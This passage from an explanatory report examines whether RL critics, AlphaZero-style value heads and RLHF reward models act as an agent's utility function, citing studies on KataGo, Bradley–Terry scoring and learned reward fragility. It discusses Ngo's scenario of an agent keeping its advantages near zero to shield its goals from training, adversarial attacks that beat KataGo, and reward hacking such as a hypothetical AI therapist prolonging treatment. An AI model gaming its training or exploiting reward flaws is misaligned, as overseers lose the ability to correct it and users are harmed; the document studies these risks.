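With the shared estimate, some updates reinforce the worst action and others discourage the best one. These errors cancel on average, as they do for any baseline, but they make learning a good policy much less steady.

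Giving the critic a label for the current level improves training but makes the critic a worse candidate for the agent's utility function. Its estimates can differ between two levels that look identical to the policy, so they would imply preferences that the policy cannot act on. The policy also plays levels outside the training set, for which the critic has not learned to use any label.

These results show that policies and critics use different information, but not that they would rank the same options differently. Showing a difference in ranking takes a test like the permeable wall.

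### One network, two networks or two copies

The policy and the critic can disagree even when they share a network. In both the CoinRun agent and Leela, the two heads share nearly the whole network. Each head weights the shared features in its own way, so the value can depend on a feature that barely affects the policy.

Sharing also has a drawback. Raileanu and Fergus argue that it pushes the policy towards clues that help only the critic, such as the colour of the background. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents trained on more levels had larger errors in their value estimates but did better on new levels. This is weak evidence, since more levels are harder to memorise whether or not the networks are shared. Their comparison of designs is more convincing. In their method, DAAC, a separate network estimates the value while the policy network learns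 to predict advantages, which depend less on how long the level is. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100 on new levels, DAAC scored 162. A version whose policy network predicted values instead did worse than DAAC in the four games where they tried it.

The two papers disagree about whether separating the policy and critic networks is enough by itself. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which policies with fully separate networks barely learned, apparently because the policy's own training signal was too noisy for it to learn to interpret images. Garcin and colleagues found that separation alone improved PPO, and that the separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

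Richard Ngo has raised the more speculative possibility that a critic could have goals of its own. He was responding to the suggestion that an agent could protect its present goals from training by behaving about as well as its critic expects. Suppose an agent's rewards have come from going to see dogs. It could see a dog occasionally, rather than looking for as many as possible, so that its advantages stayed near zero and training barely changed it.

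Ngo's reply was that this depends on whether the actor and the critic have the same goals, and he considered three arrangements:

- If they are separate models, the critic will most likely report accurately that the agent is doing worse than it could.
- If they are copies of one model, it matters whether the model's goals refer to itself. Two copies that each want *themselves* to survive have different goals, while two copies that want dogs to be happy have the same one. It also matters how easily they can coordinate.
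- If they are two heads on one network, they might be two kinds of output from a single agent. The value estimates then wouldn't have to match past experience, because the heads could work together to influence their own training.

Simple arithmetic supports the first point, as long as the agent sometimes does better. Suppose it sees one dog 90% of the time and two dogs 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 per dog. An accurate critic outputs 1.1, so the advantage is −0.1 for seeing one dog and +0.9 for seeing two, and training makes seeing two dogs more likely. If the agent never saw two dogs, the critic's estimate would settle at 1 and the advantage at zero. The agent's plan would then work without any help from the critic.

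There are two problems with the third point. Training keeps correcting the value head towards the returns the agent gets, so a false estimate would have to survive that correction. Even if it did, it would have little influence on the policy unless λ was well below 1.

The CoinRun result is also evidence against assuming that two heads form a single coherent agent. However, Ngo's scenario requires a network that reasons about its own training, and the CoinRun network was small and showed no sign of doing so. None of the critics in these studies has shown signs of having goals either. If a critic did have goals, it would choose its value estimates for their effect on training, so they would be an unreliable guide to what either the critic or the policy wanted.

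## Is the value estimate the utility of a system that plans with it?

A value estimate is most plausibly a utility function in a system that plans with it. Leela's search, for example, corrects most of its policy head's mistakes by examining possible continuations and evaluating them with the value head. Reversing the sign of a PPO agent's critic after training would not change its behavior, but doing the same to AlphaZero's value head would make the program head for positions it was likely to lose, at least until its search could reach the end of the game.

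So the value head passes the causal test. It is less clear how much each choice depends on the value estimate, and whether the system pursues high estimates or the outcomes they predict.

### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations more deeply than others. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the details. For each move a in a position s, the program stores four numbers:

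- N(s,a), how many times the search has tried the move;
- W(s,a), the sum of the values it found afterwards;
- Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a), the average of those values;
- P(s,a), the probability that the policy head gives the move before any search, called the *prior*.

One round of search is a *simulation*. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a)),

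where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior that the search has rarely tried.

When the program reaches a position that isn't in its tree yet, it runs the network once. The policy head gives priors for the next moves, and the value head gives a value v. If the game is over, the program sets v to the actual result instead. It then goes back along the path, adding 1 to N and v to W for every move, with the sign of v reversed for the opponent's moves.

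After the last simulation, the program picks a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ). With τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the visit counts. With τ close to 0, the program almost always plays the most visited move.

Suppose there are two legal moves, c = 1.5, and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has a prior of 0.8, 80 visits and a Q of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.2, 20 visits and a Q of 0.30. The scores are

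A: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 10/81 ≈ 0.25

B: 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 10/21 ≈ 0.44

so the next simulation goes to B. But if the search stops here, the program plays A, because A has more visits. This can happen when B looked bad at first and the search has only just found the continuation that makes it work. If both Q-values stayed the same, the next 61 simulations would all go to B, and B would then be the most visited move.

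A single value-head output has little effect on this process. B's 20 visits have a total value of 6. If the next simulation reaches a position worth 0.72, the total becomes 6.72 and Q rises only from 0.30 to 0.32. The Q that guides the search averages many value-head outputs, most of them for positions several moves ahead.

### What the search maximises

The selection formula was a handmade rule of thumb, but it turns out to approximate a well-defined optimisation problem. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the shares of visits follow the probabilities y(a) that maximise

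Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ · Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/y(a)].

The first sum is the average value of the chosen moves. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it penalises choices that depart from the policy head's prior. With k legal moves and N simulations in total, the weight of the penalty is

λ = c√N / (k + N),

which shrinks as the search goes on. The table applies this to moves A and B, holding their Q-values at 0.10 and 0.30.

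| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | Share of B in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 94% |

After a short search, the system mostly follows the policy head, even though its value estimates are higher for B. After a long search, it mostly chooses B. An observer who assumed that AlphaZero maximises its value estimate would therefore be nearly right after a long search but usually wrong after a short one.

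The visit counts can also lag behind the solution. At 100 simulations, B's share should be 54% but is 20%. Grill and colleagues tested whether this matters with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. With 5 simulations per move on Ms. Pac-Man, a version that used the exact solution did much better than the original. From about 24 simulations, the two were comparable.

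The penalty also affects the uniqueness test. Replacing a utility function u with 2u doesn't change an agent's preferences, but doubling every output of the value head changes what AlphaZero does, because the values become larger relative to the penalty. In the example with 100 simulations, B's share in the solution would rise from 54% to 73%. So the scale of the value head's outputs, unlike the scale of a utility function, is meaningful because it sets how far the search will depart from the prior.

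The prior can be very good by itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, which was trained by AlphaZero's method and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They estimate that it plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and much better than the best humans with 4,096 simulations per move. Those superhuman moves come from combining the two heads, so neither head alone fully describes what the program is aiming for.

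### Wrong values behind perfect play

In small games that have been solved, the result under perfect play is known for every position, so researchers can compare the value head's estimates with it. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on three such games: noughts and crosses, a four-by-four version of it, and Connect Four.

In ordinary noughts and crosses, the program quickly learned to play perfectly. The researchers then measured the value head's squared error on every legal position. This error is 4 when the network predicts a certain loss in a won position, and it was above 3 in about 4% of positions. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. In one example, the policy head picked the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. This is the reverse of Leela's forgotten puzzles, where the value head favoured the right move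 and the policy head didn't.

Perfect play can hide such errors because the program avoids many of the positions where its value head is wrong. In the others, a short search often reaches the end of the game, where the program gets the result from the rules instead of the value head. Grupen and colleagues say that search masks the problem.

To find positions with large value errors in the larger games, the researchers made a trained AlphaZero play itself 100,000 times while taking the move its search ranked lowest. They found 10,241 such endgame positions in four-by-four noughts and crosses and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared error in the Connect Four positions was 2.36, equivalent to an error of about 1.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. Because the researchers chose these positions for their errors, the average shows how large the errors can be, but not how common they are. The networks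 were also small, and the program used only 25 to 50 simulations per move in training.

Grupen and colleagues also built a second policy from the values alone, to measure how much the policy and the value head contradict each other. This second policy gives each move a probability proportional to exp(v), where v is the value of the position the move leads to. Their measure of misalignment is the KL divergence between the search's move probabilities and this value-based policy. It averaged 1.41 in the bad positions from four-by-four noughts and crosses and 0.975 in those from Connect Four.

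These figures are hard to interpret, because the measure isn't zero even when the two heads agree. Take a Connect Four position with seven legal moves, of which one wins and six lose, and suppose every value is exactly right. The value-based policy gives the winning move a probability of

e¹ / (e¹ + 6e⁻¹) ≈ 0.55.

A program that always plays the winning move then has a misalignment of ln(1/0.55), or about 0.60. If all seven moves win and the program always plays the same one, the misalignment is ln 7, or about 1.95, although nothing is wrong with either head. This may explain why AlphaZero, when trained from random starting positions, learned nearly perfect values and still scored badly on misalignment.

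The errors in the values themselves don't depend on this measure. They arise because AlphaZero's training loss has separate terms for the policy and value heads, and no term that penalises disagreement between them. Grupen and colleagues made the program choose some of its training moves by value alone, and also trained it on the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped boards where its estimates were least consistent. With both changes, the average error in the bad Connect Four positions fell from 2.36 to 1.29.

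That second change was useful because the original value head sometimes gave quite different values to a board and its mirror image. A utility function over game positions should give both the same value, since they are equivalent in the game.

### Confident of winning a lost game

In full-sized Go, search can't reach the end of the game from most positions, so it can't make up for the value head's errors as reliably. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

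For most of such a game, KataGo predicts that it will win with over 99% confidence. The prediction then collapses, often just one move before the capture. More search helped, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Games KataGo lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Other networks have the same weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other players have since used it against several other programs.

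An earlier version of the attack got KataGo to end the game by passing while KataGo was behind on points. This attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Without search, KataGo never uses its value head to choose a move, so those losses are not evidence about the value head. The ring attack, by contrast, beats KataGo when it searches and uses the value head thousands of times before each move.

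Two descriptions fit the games with the rings, and both predict the same moves. KataGo may want to win and falsely believe that its ring is safe. Or it may want whatever its value head scores highly, including positions with a doomed ring of stones, and get what it wants until the capture. As with the lock that jams half the time, a single number can't separate how likely a win is from how much it is worth.

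The evidence favours the explanation that KataGo has a false belief about rings of stones, rather than a preference for them. More search should correct a false belief but leave a preference unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that when KataGo searches more, it judges decisive positions more accurately and loses less often. If it preferred rings, deeper search should have helped it build them. Its value estimate also dropped as soon as it detected the coming capture.

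KataGo's developers later started 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. An updated network that ran 32 simulations per move lost none of 50 games to the original attacker. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against an updated network running 4,096 simulations, again by forming rings. Training on lost games could have corrected a false belief, but it would also have removed an odd preference, so the improved defence doesn't help us tell which one the network had.

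Still, attributing the odd preference to KataGo gives better predictions here. Someone who assumed that KataGo would do whatever wins the game would have been wrong in 36 of the 50 games at 10 million simulations, while someone who assumed that it would maximise its value estimate would have expected it to build the ring and neglect its defence. For a safety researcher predicting what a system will do with a realistic amount of computation, knowing the value estimate may matter more than knowing whether the system has a false belief or a strange goal.

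### Are learned values what a planner is trying to achieve?

Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, gives a general argument for treating a planner's learned values as its goals. The argument concerns agents that learn a model of the world and a value function, and choose plans that the value function rates highly. These agents cannot use the real reward function to evaluate imagined futures. An agent deciding whether to design a new kind of microscope has to judge the idea with what it has learned, because it has not yet received any reward for it.

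Byrnes describes such an agent as a planner that tries to satisfy its desires, paired with a simple-minded demon that edits those desires whenever they disagree with the reward. If the agent gives a scenario 10 points of desire and the scenario earns a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire for whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The pair as a whole maximises reward, at least roughly, but the planner pursues its current desires.

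On Byrnes's account, an agent could plan well and still not aim at reward. A child learns that candy predicts certain rewards and comes to want candy. Years later, the same person learns that certain signals in the brain predict those rewards just as well. But the rewards are no longer surprising, so there is no prediction error that would make the person want the signals. Byrnes expects that a planner may end up with some desire for reward itself, as many people seem to, alongside many other desires.

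Although Byrnes thinks that these values are a real part of how the agent decides, he avoids calling them a utility function. Many readers take the term to imply that the desires concern only future states, that they are consistent with one another, and that they merely summarise behaviour. He expects none of these to hold in general. The demon works by rules of thumb, so an agent may find the same plan attractive or unattractive depending on how it thinks about it. The mirrored boards in Grupen and colleagues' experiment are a small example of this.

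When an agent plans, its value function outputs a number that determines which plan looks good. KataGo, for example, used its value estimates to choose moves for most of the game, long before any result could correct them. One objection is that a value function is only a forecast, and a person can forecast rain without wanting it. Byrnes has answered that "predicts reward" describes what training adjusts the value function towards, much as a comment in a program describes what the code is supposed to do.

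This is a good answer for the causal test. The ranking test needs more care, because a planner that earns rewards along the way can't choose by the value function alone. In the key-and-door world, a planner that compared only state values would keep the key forever. A working planner adds the reward it predicts along the way, so opening the door is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9.

Byrnes therefore gives his agents a learned prediction of immediate reward as well as a value function, and notes that MuZero has both. The total they give for a whole plan is a better candidate for the agent's utility than the value function alone. Reward shaping also doesn't change how these totals rank the plans open to the agent, because it shifts them all by the same amount. This agrees with the earlier result that an agent's utility function is defined over whole courses of events.

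Chess and Go have no rewards before the end of the game, so the total for a plan is the value of the position it leads to. That value is an *expected* utility, and the utility is the result of the game.

### Could developers align the critic?

If a planner's learned values determine what it tries to do, developers might be able to align it by editing those values. *Human preferences as RL critic values* (Herd, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Herd suggests that human preferences may largely come from something like a critic, which learns to value even abstract ideas such as freedom. An AI system built the same way would have a single critic that scores whatever the system is thinking about as a possible goal. Developers could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic.

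Herd acknowledges that developers would still have to decide what they want, find the right concepts inside the network, and stop the values from drifting as the system learned more. The plan also requires a system that represents its goals explicitly, which Herd says current systems don't do.

One commenter on the essay objected that a person's values are not all in the critic. Heroin would be highly rewarding to almost anyone who took it, but most people don't want to take it. In the commenter's view, this reluctance is a learned behaviour stored in the actor, and someone who could examine only the brain's reward circuitry would miss it. Herd replied that when people think through the consequences, the critic also evaluates the withdrawal and the ruined life, and assigns them a very negative value that counts against taking the drug.

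Herd has the stronger argument about heroin. The objection confuses the reward a person would get from the drug with the value that the person's critic gives to a plan to obtain it. The critic can give that plan a low value even if the person has never tried heroin. But the commenter's broader point about habits holds, and Herd partly accepts it, granting that habitual actions may not involve the critic at all.

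In AlphaZero, the prior plays the role of a habit. The policy head learned it by imitating past searches, which relied on earlier versions of the value head. In the example with moves A and B, the prior of 0.8 for A might date from when the value head rated A more highly. If a developer edited the value head today to favour B, a search of 10 simulations would still give B a share of only about 31%. The edit would change the program's behaviour fully only after a long search or further training. A developer who aligned the critic of such a system would therefore also have to check the policy, especially for decisions the system makes quickly.

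### What happens when the search goes deeper

Alex Turner and Gwern Branwen have disagreed about whether AlphaZero pursues its reward. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, extends his earlier argument that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal. Gwern objected that this argument leaves out planners such as AlphaZero, and Turner replied that it covers them too. He argued that a system that searches using a value head trained on reward might aim at something that correlated with reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger". Turner accepts that a system would be optimising for reward if most of its strength came from searching directly on the reward, but says that AlphaZero doesn't work that way.

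Gwern replies that as the search tree grows, more of its branches reach the end of a game, where the program uses the true result. With enough simulations, the tree would cover the whole game and the value head's errors would no longer matter. On this view, the value head is a cache of approximate answers, kept so the search doesn't have to work everything out again, and adding a cache to a program doesn't change what the program computes.

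Gwern also points out that a Go program of this kind will often give up territory to make its win more secure when it is ahead, and take large risks when it is behind. Suppose one move wins by half a point with probability 0.99 and another wins by 20 points with probability 0.95. A program that valued territory for its own sake would choose the second, but AlphaZero's method favours the first. This is good evidence that in ordinary play the program's choices depend on whether it wins, not on the margin. However, it is evidence against only one rival goal, maximizing territory, and a value head can still be wrong about which positions win.

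The two positions conflict less than the exchange suggests, because they describe different amounts of search. In noughts and crosses, 25 simulations are often enough to reach the end of the game, so the program can play perfectly even with a value head that is sometimes badly wrong. In Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, KataGo still lost most of its games to a weak player with one good trick, even when it used 10 million simulations. Gwern is right about the effect of more search, but at any practical amount of search in Go, the value head still decides many of the moves.

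Gwern's argument also relies on search reaching true results, which it can't do in most real tasks. In chess and Go, the program contains the rules, which give the correct result at the end of every branch. MuZero and Byrnes's agents learn to predict rewards, so when they imagine a plan in more detail, each step and reward is another learned prediction. Deeper search then finds the plan that is best according to what the agent has learned, with no true result to converge on. Such an agent can correct its values only by acting and seeing what happens.

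KataGo's value estimates improve with more search because searching with the rules of Go can reveal errors in them. If a planner has nothing that can reveal errors in its values, more search only helps it find plans that those values rate highly. That makes it much harder to say that the agent is pursuing the reward and merely has false beliefs about it.

### Utility functions that have to be learned

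Beren Millidge, then a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, argued in 2023 that advanced planners will have to rely on learned utility functions. He doubts that anyone could write a fixed utility function by hand for a complex goal, though many thought experiments about AI assume an agent that has one, such as a function that counts paperclips. If the function counts the paperclips the agent can see, the agent loses utility whenever it looks away, so it will spend its time staring at paperclips. If the function instead counts paperclips in the agent's internal model of the world, its programmers would need to know in advance how a far more advanced system will represent paperclips, and the function could break whenever that representation changed.

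The alternative is to train a network on examples of situations and how good they are. Millidge sees some advantages in this. Developers could correct the network's errors after deployment by supplying more examples. Its value estimates might also generalize to new situations about as well as the system's abilities do, because the network would resemble the rest of the system.

The main difficulty is that a planner searches for whatever the learned function scores highest, including plans it overrates by mistake. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, it will overestimate the plan it chooses by about 2.5. The overestimate grows with the number of plans. AlphaZero is partly protected because Q averages many outputs of the value head, so a single extreme output has little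 effect. Averaging doesn't help when the value head makes the same mistake throughout a branch, as KataGo's did with the rings.

Millidge expected that a planner which optimized its learned utility function too hard would act incoherently, because it would be optimizing for noise, and that this would limit the damage it could do. A commenter replied that choosing the best plan by *any* fixed utility function is coherent, so the agent would competently pursue some bizarre goal. This reply seems stronger. In the steering-wheel example, an actor trained on a mistaken critic settled firmly on 0.8 when the best setting was 0.5, and it did not behave erratically.

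Millidge lists AlphaGo's value function as one way that existing systems cope without a perfect utility function. It is a learned approximation, so it isn't guaranteed to be as consistent as a true utility function. But a value function predicts future rewards, whereas a network trained on examples of situations and how good they are would score the situation itself. Of the scoring models that developers already train, the reward model is the closest to such a network.

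## What does a reward model's score measure?

Developers train a reward model entirely on comparisons between answers, which limits what its score can mean.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

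Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. For each labelled pair, the training loss is

−ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

which is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Suppose 100 judges compare the same two answers and 73 prefer the first. The total loss is then lowest at a gap of about 1, because widening the gap further would cost more on the 27 dissenting judgements than it would save on the other 73.

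So the gap between two scores shows how reliably judges prefer one answer to the other, which can be very different from how much better it is. Suppose judges compare a flawless medical answer with two flawed versions. One has a typo, and 95% of judges prefer the flawless answer to it. The other recommends a dangerous dose, but many judges don't notice, so only 73% prefer the flawless answer. The typo lowers the score by 2.9 points and the dangerous dose lowers it by 1, so the dangerous answer scores higher than the one with the typo. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

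### Why scores for different prompts can't be compared

Adding a different amount f(x) to the scores for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the added amount cancels:

[r(x,y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + f(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) therefore treats reward functions that differ only by some f(x) as equivalent. The two columns of scores below fit any set of comparisons equally well.

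| Prompt | Answer | Score | Score after adding 5 for the poem and −5 for chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday poem | Charming | 2 | 7 |
| Write a birthday poem | Dull | 1 | 6 |
| I have chest pain | Correct advice | 4 | −1 |
| I have chest pain | Dangerous advice | −3 | −8 |

In the first column, correct advice about chest pain is the best of the four outcomes. In the second, it is worse than a dull poem. A utility function over outcomes would have to fix one ranking, for instance so that an agent with time for only one task could choose which to do. The comparisons fit both columns, so the score fails the uniqueness test. Reward shaping leaves the same ambiguity in Q-values, with states in place of prompts and actions in place of answers.

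A trained reward model outputs a particular number for each answer, but the overall level of its scores is largely arbitrary. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the same question and the same set of very short answers. One model's scores averaged −30.4 and another's averaged +16.6. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers sometimes shift the scores so that the average for every prompt is zero. An average poem and average medical advice then count as equally good, but only by convention.

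### Whose ranking is it?

Judges often disagree for reasons that the reward model never receives as input, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge was following. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these reasons *hidden context*. The reward model still has to give each answer a single score, so the score blends the judgements.

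Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme, is very useful to low-income students and a minor distraction to everyone else. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But users prefer the answer that omits the grants in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 higher.

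Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how a reward model's scores combine the preferences of judges who disagree. With unlimited data covering every pair of answers equally, the scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of judges who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. B's Borda count is 70% and A's is 60%, so B gets the highest score even though most judges prefer A.

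| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most judges prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judges' preferences would predict that 58% of them prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The order of two answers can also depend on a third that no judge ranks first. Without answer C, A would have scored higher than B.

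A better method of fitting the scores wouldn't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can fail to determine which answer has the higher expected utility, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the judge prefers the winner. The ranking is correct in some cases, such as when the disagreements are random noise of the same kind for every answer.

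They also found the effect in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, judges chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with judges about helpfulness |
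|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves gives each answer a single score that is a compromise between two criteria, and the score doesn't show when they conflict. The researchers therefore tried models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. With one of these models, ranking answers by the bottom of the range instead of the average cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy about helpfulness.

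### When means score as ends

A different problem can arise even with a single, perfectly consistent judge. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is the reason, a helpful assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that misreads her choice as enjoyment will cook more vegetables.

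Judges who compare short clips of an agent's behaviour create the same ambiguity. They tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, because they expect it to lead to something good. But the standard training method assumes that they consider only the rewards within the clip. The learned reward r̂ can then become a mixture of the true reward r and the value function V, which itself mixes means with ends:

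r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV.

Here V is the value under the best policy, and β (0 < β ≤ 1) measures the confusion. Marklund and colleagues prove that β can reach 1, which happens if judges compare single steps from the same state and fully account for the value of the state each step leads to.

It might seem harmless to reward an agent for being in promising states, but Marklund and colleagues construct an example in which even a small β leads to the worst possible behaviour. It has three states:

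- the *common state*, with a reward of 0, where each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε;
- the *instrumental goal*, with a reward of −1, where the agent can either stay or move on;
- the *terminal goal*, with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and M = 20. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

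Now suppose the learned reward is 93% true reward and 7% value. The instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal, so its value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's. If we set the common state's value to zero, the learned reward at the instrumental goal is 0.93 × (−1) + 0.07 × 18.6, or about 0.37. Staying there earns 0.37 per step under the learned reward and going round earns 0.20, so an agent that maximises the learned reward will stay, which is the worst policy.

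The reward shaping that Ng and colleagues describe avoids this problem. With γ = 1, it rewards the agent for reaching a promising state but not for staying there.

Marklund and colleagues expect severe failures when the agent can't often revisit the states with high reward and can often revisit some state that has high value but earns much less reward than average. They point to a 2018 experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high while the agent was on the ladder, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

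The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward model gives high scores for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute. Curing the patient would end the sessions and the rewards, so the therapist might repeat that one-minute exercise indefinitely.

The theorem about small amounts of confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues don't expect real reward models to be exact mixtures of reward and value. A chatbot that writes one answer and receives one score can't linger in a promising state. The danger is greater when a reward model scores every turn of a long conversation or every stage of a long task.

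### The best and worst possible answers

The theory describes ideally trained reward models. To see what real ones had learned, Christian and colleagues gave them the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 gave its highest score to "freedom" and many of its lowest to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some terms for minority groups. The researchers suspect these terms appear disproportionately in the rejected answers in the training data.

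Asking for the *worst* thing ever did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. This is reasonable for a model that scores replies, since "depends" can be an acceptable reply to either question, but it shows that the score doesn't measure how good the thing named in the reply is.

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that 12,515 users of a website had made about which of two things they rank higher. On average, a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the users, and about 78% the same way as another reward model. The users ranked "Universe" first, but one model ranked "Sports bra" first, and the average rank of "Universe" among the models was 320th.

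The comparison with people is weak evidence about ordinary use, because these users aren't a representative sample and very short answers differ greatly from the long ones reward models usually score. The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss, because all ten ranked near the top of the same public leaderboard.

Some of the disagreement between reward models comes from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared how reward models score words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "family". Across 54 versions of a question, about half of them asking for the worst thing, reward models built on Llama favoured achievement words more than those built on Gemma did. The probabilities that the original language models gave these words differed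 in the same way.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took around 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many didn't close the gap between either of them and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen. A reward model's score therefore depends partly on the text its language model learned from before training on any comparisons.

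### Training a new agent on an old reward model

If a reward model has captured a task, a new agent trained with it should learn that task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using simulated judges that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which rules out the problems with human judges. They trained an agent and a reward model together, with the judges comparing clips of the agent's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch.

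One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Giving the first agent more training between rounds of comparisons made it run better, but the new agents then did worse by the true reward. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled first agent mostly produces clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy attempts that a new agent starts with.

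Their other task was a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents spent little time in the outer room, so the reward models had little data about it and sometimes scored parts of it too high. Some new agents earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged the outputs of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the agent trained alongside those models.

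These reward models failed the transfer test even though the first agents performed well, so checking only the first agents' behaviour would not have revealed the problem. An earlier study, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), found a similar problem by looking inside a reward model for a simple grid game. The model's outputs closely matched the true reward in training, but it computed them differently. In a changed version of the game, it would have rewarded the agent for going to an object that destroys the goal.

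These tasks are all simple, and later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. New agents trained on the corrected functions did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, the new agents did worse when they trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair.

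### Checkers, AI judges and rubrics

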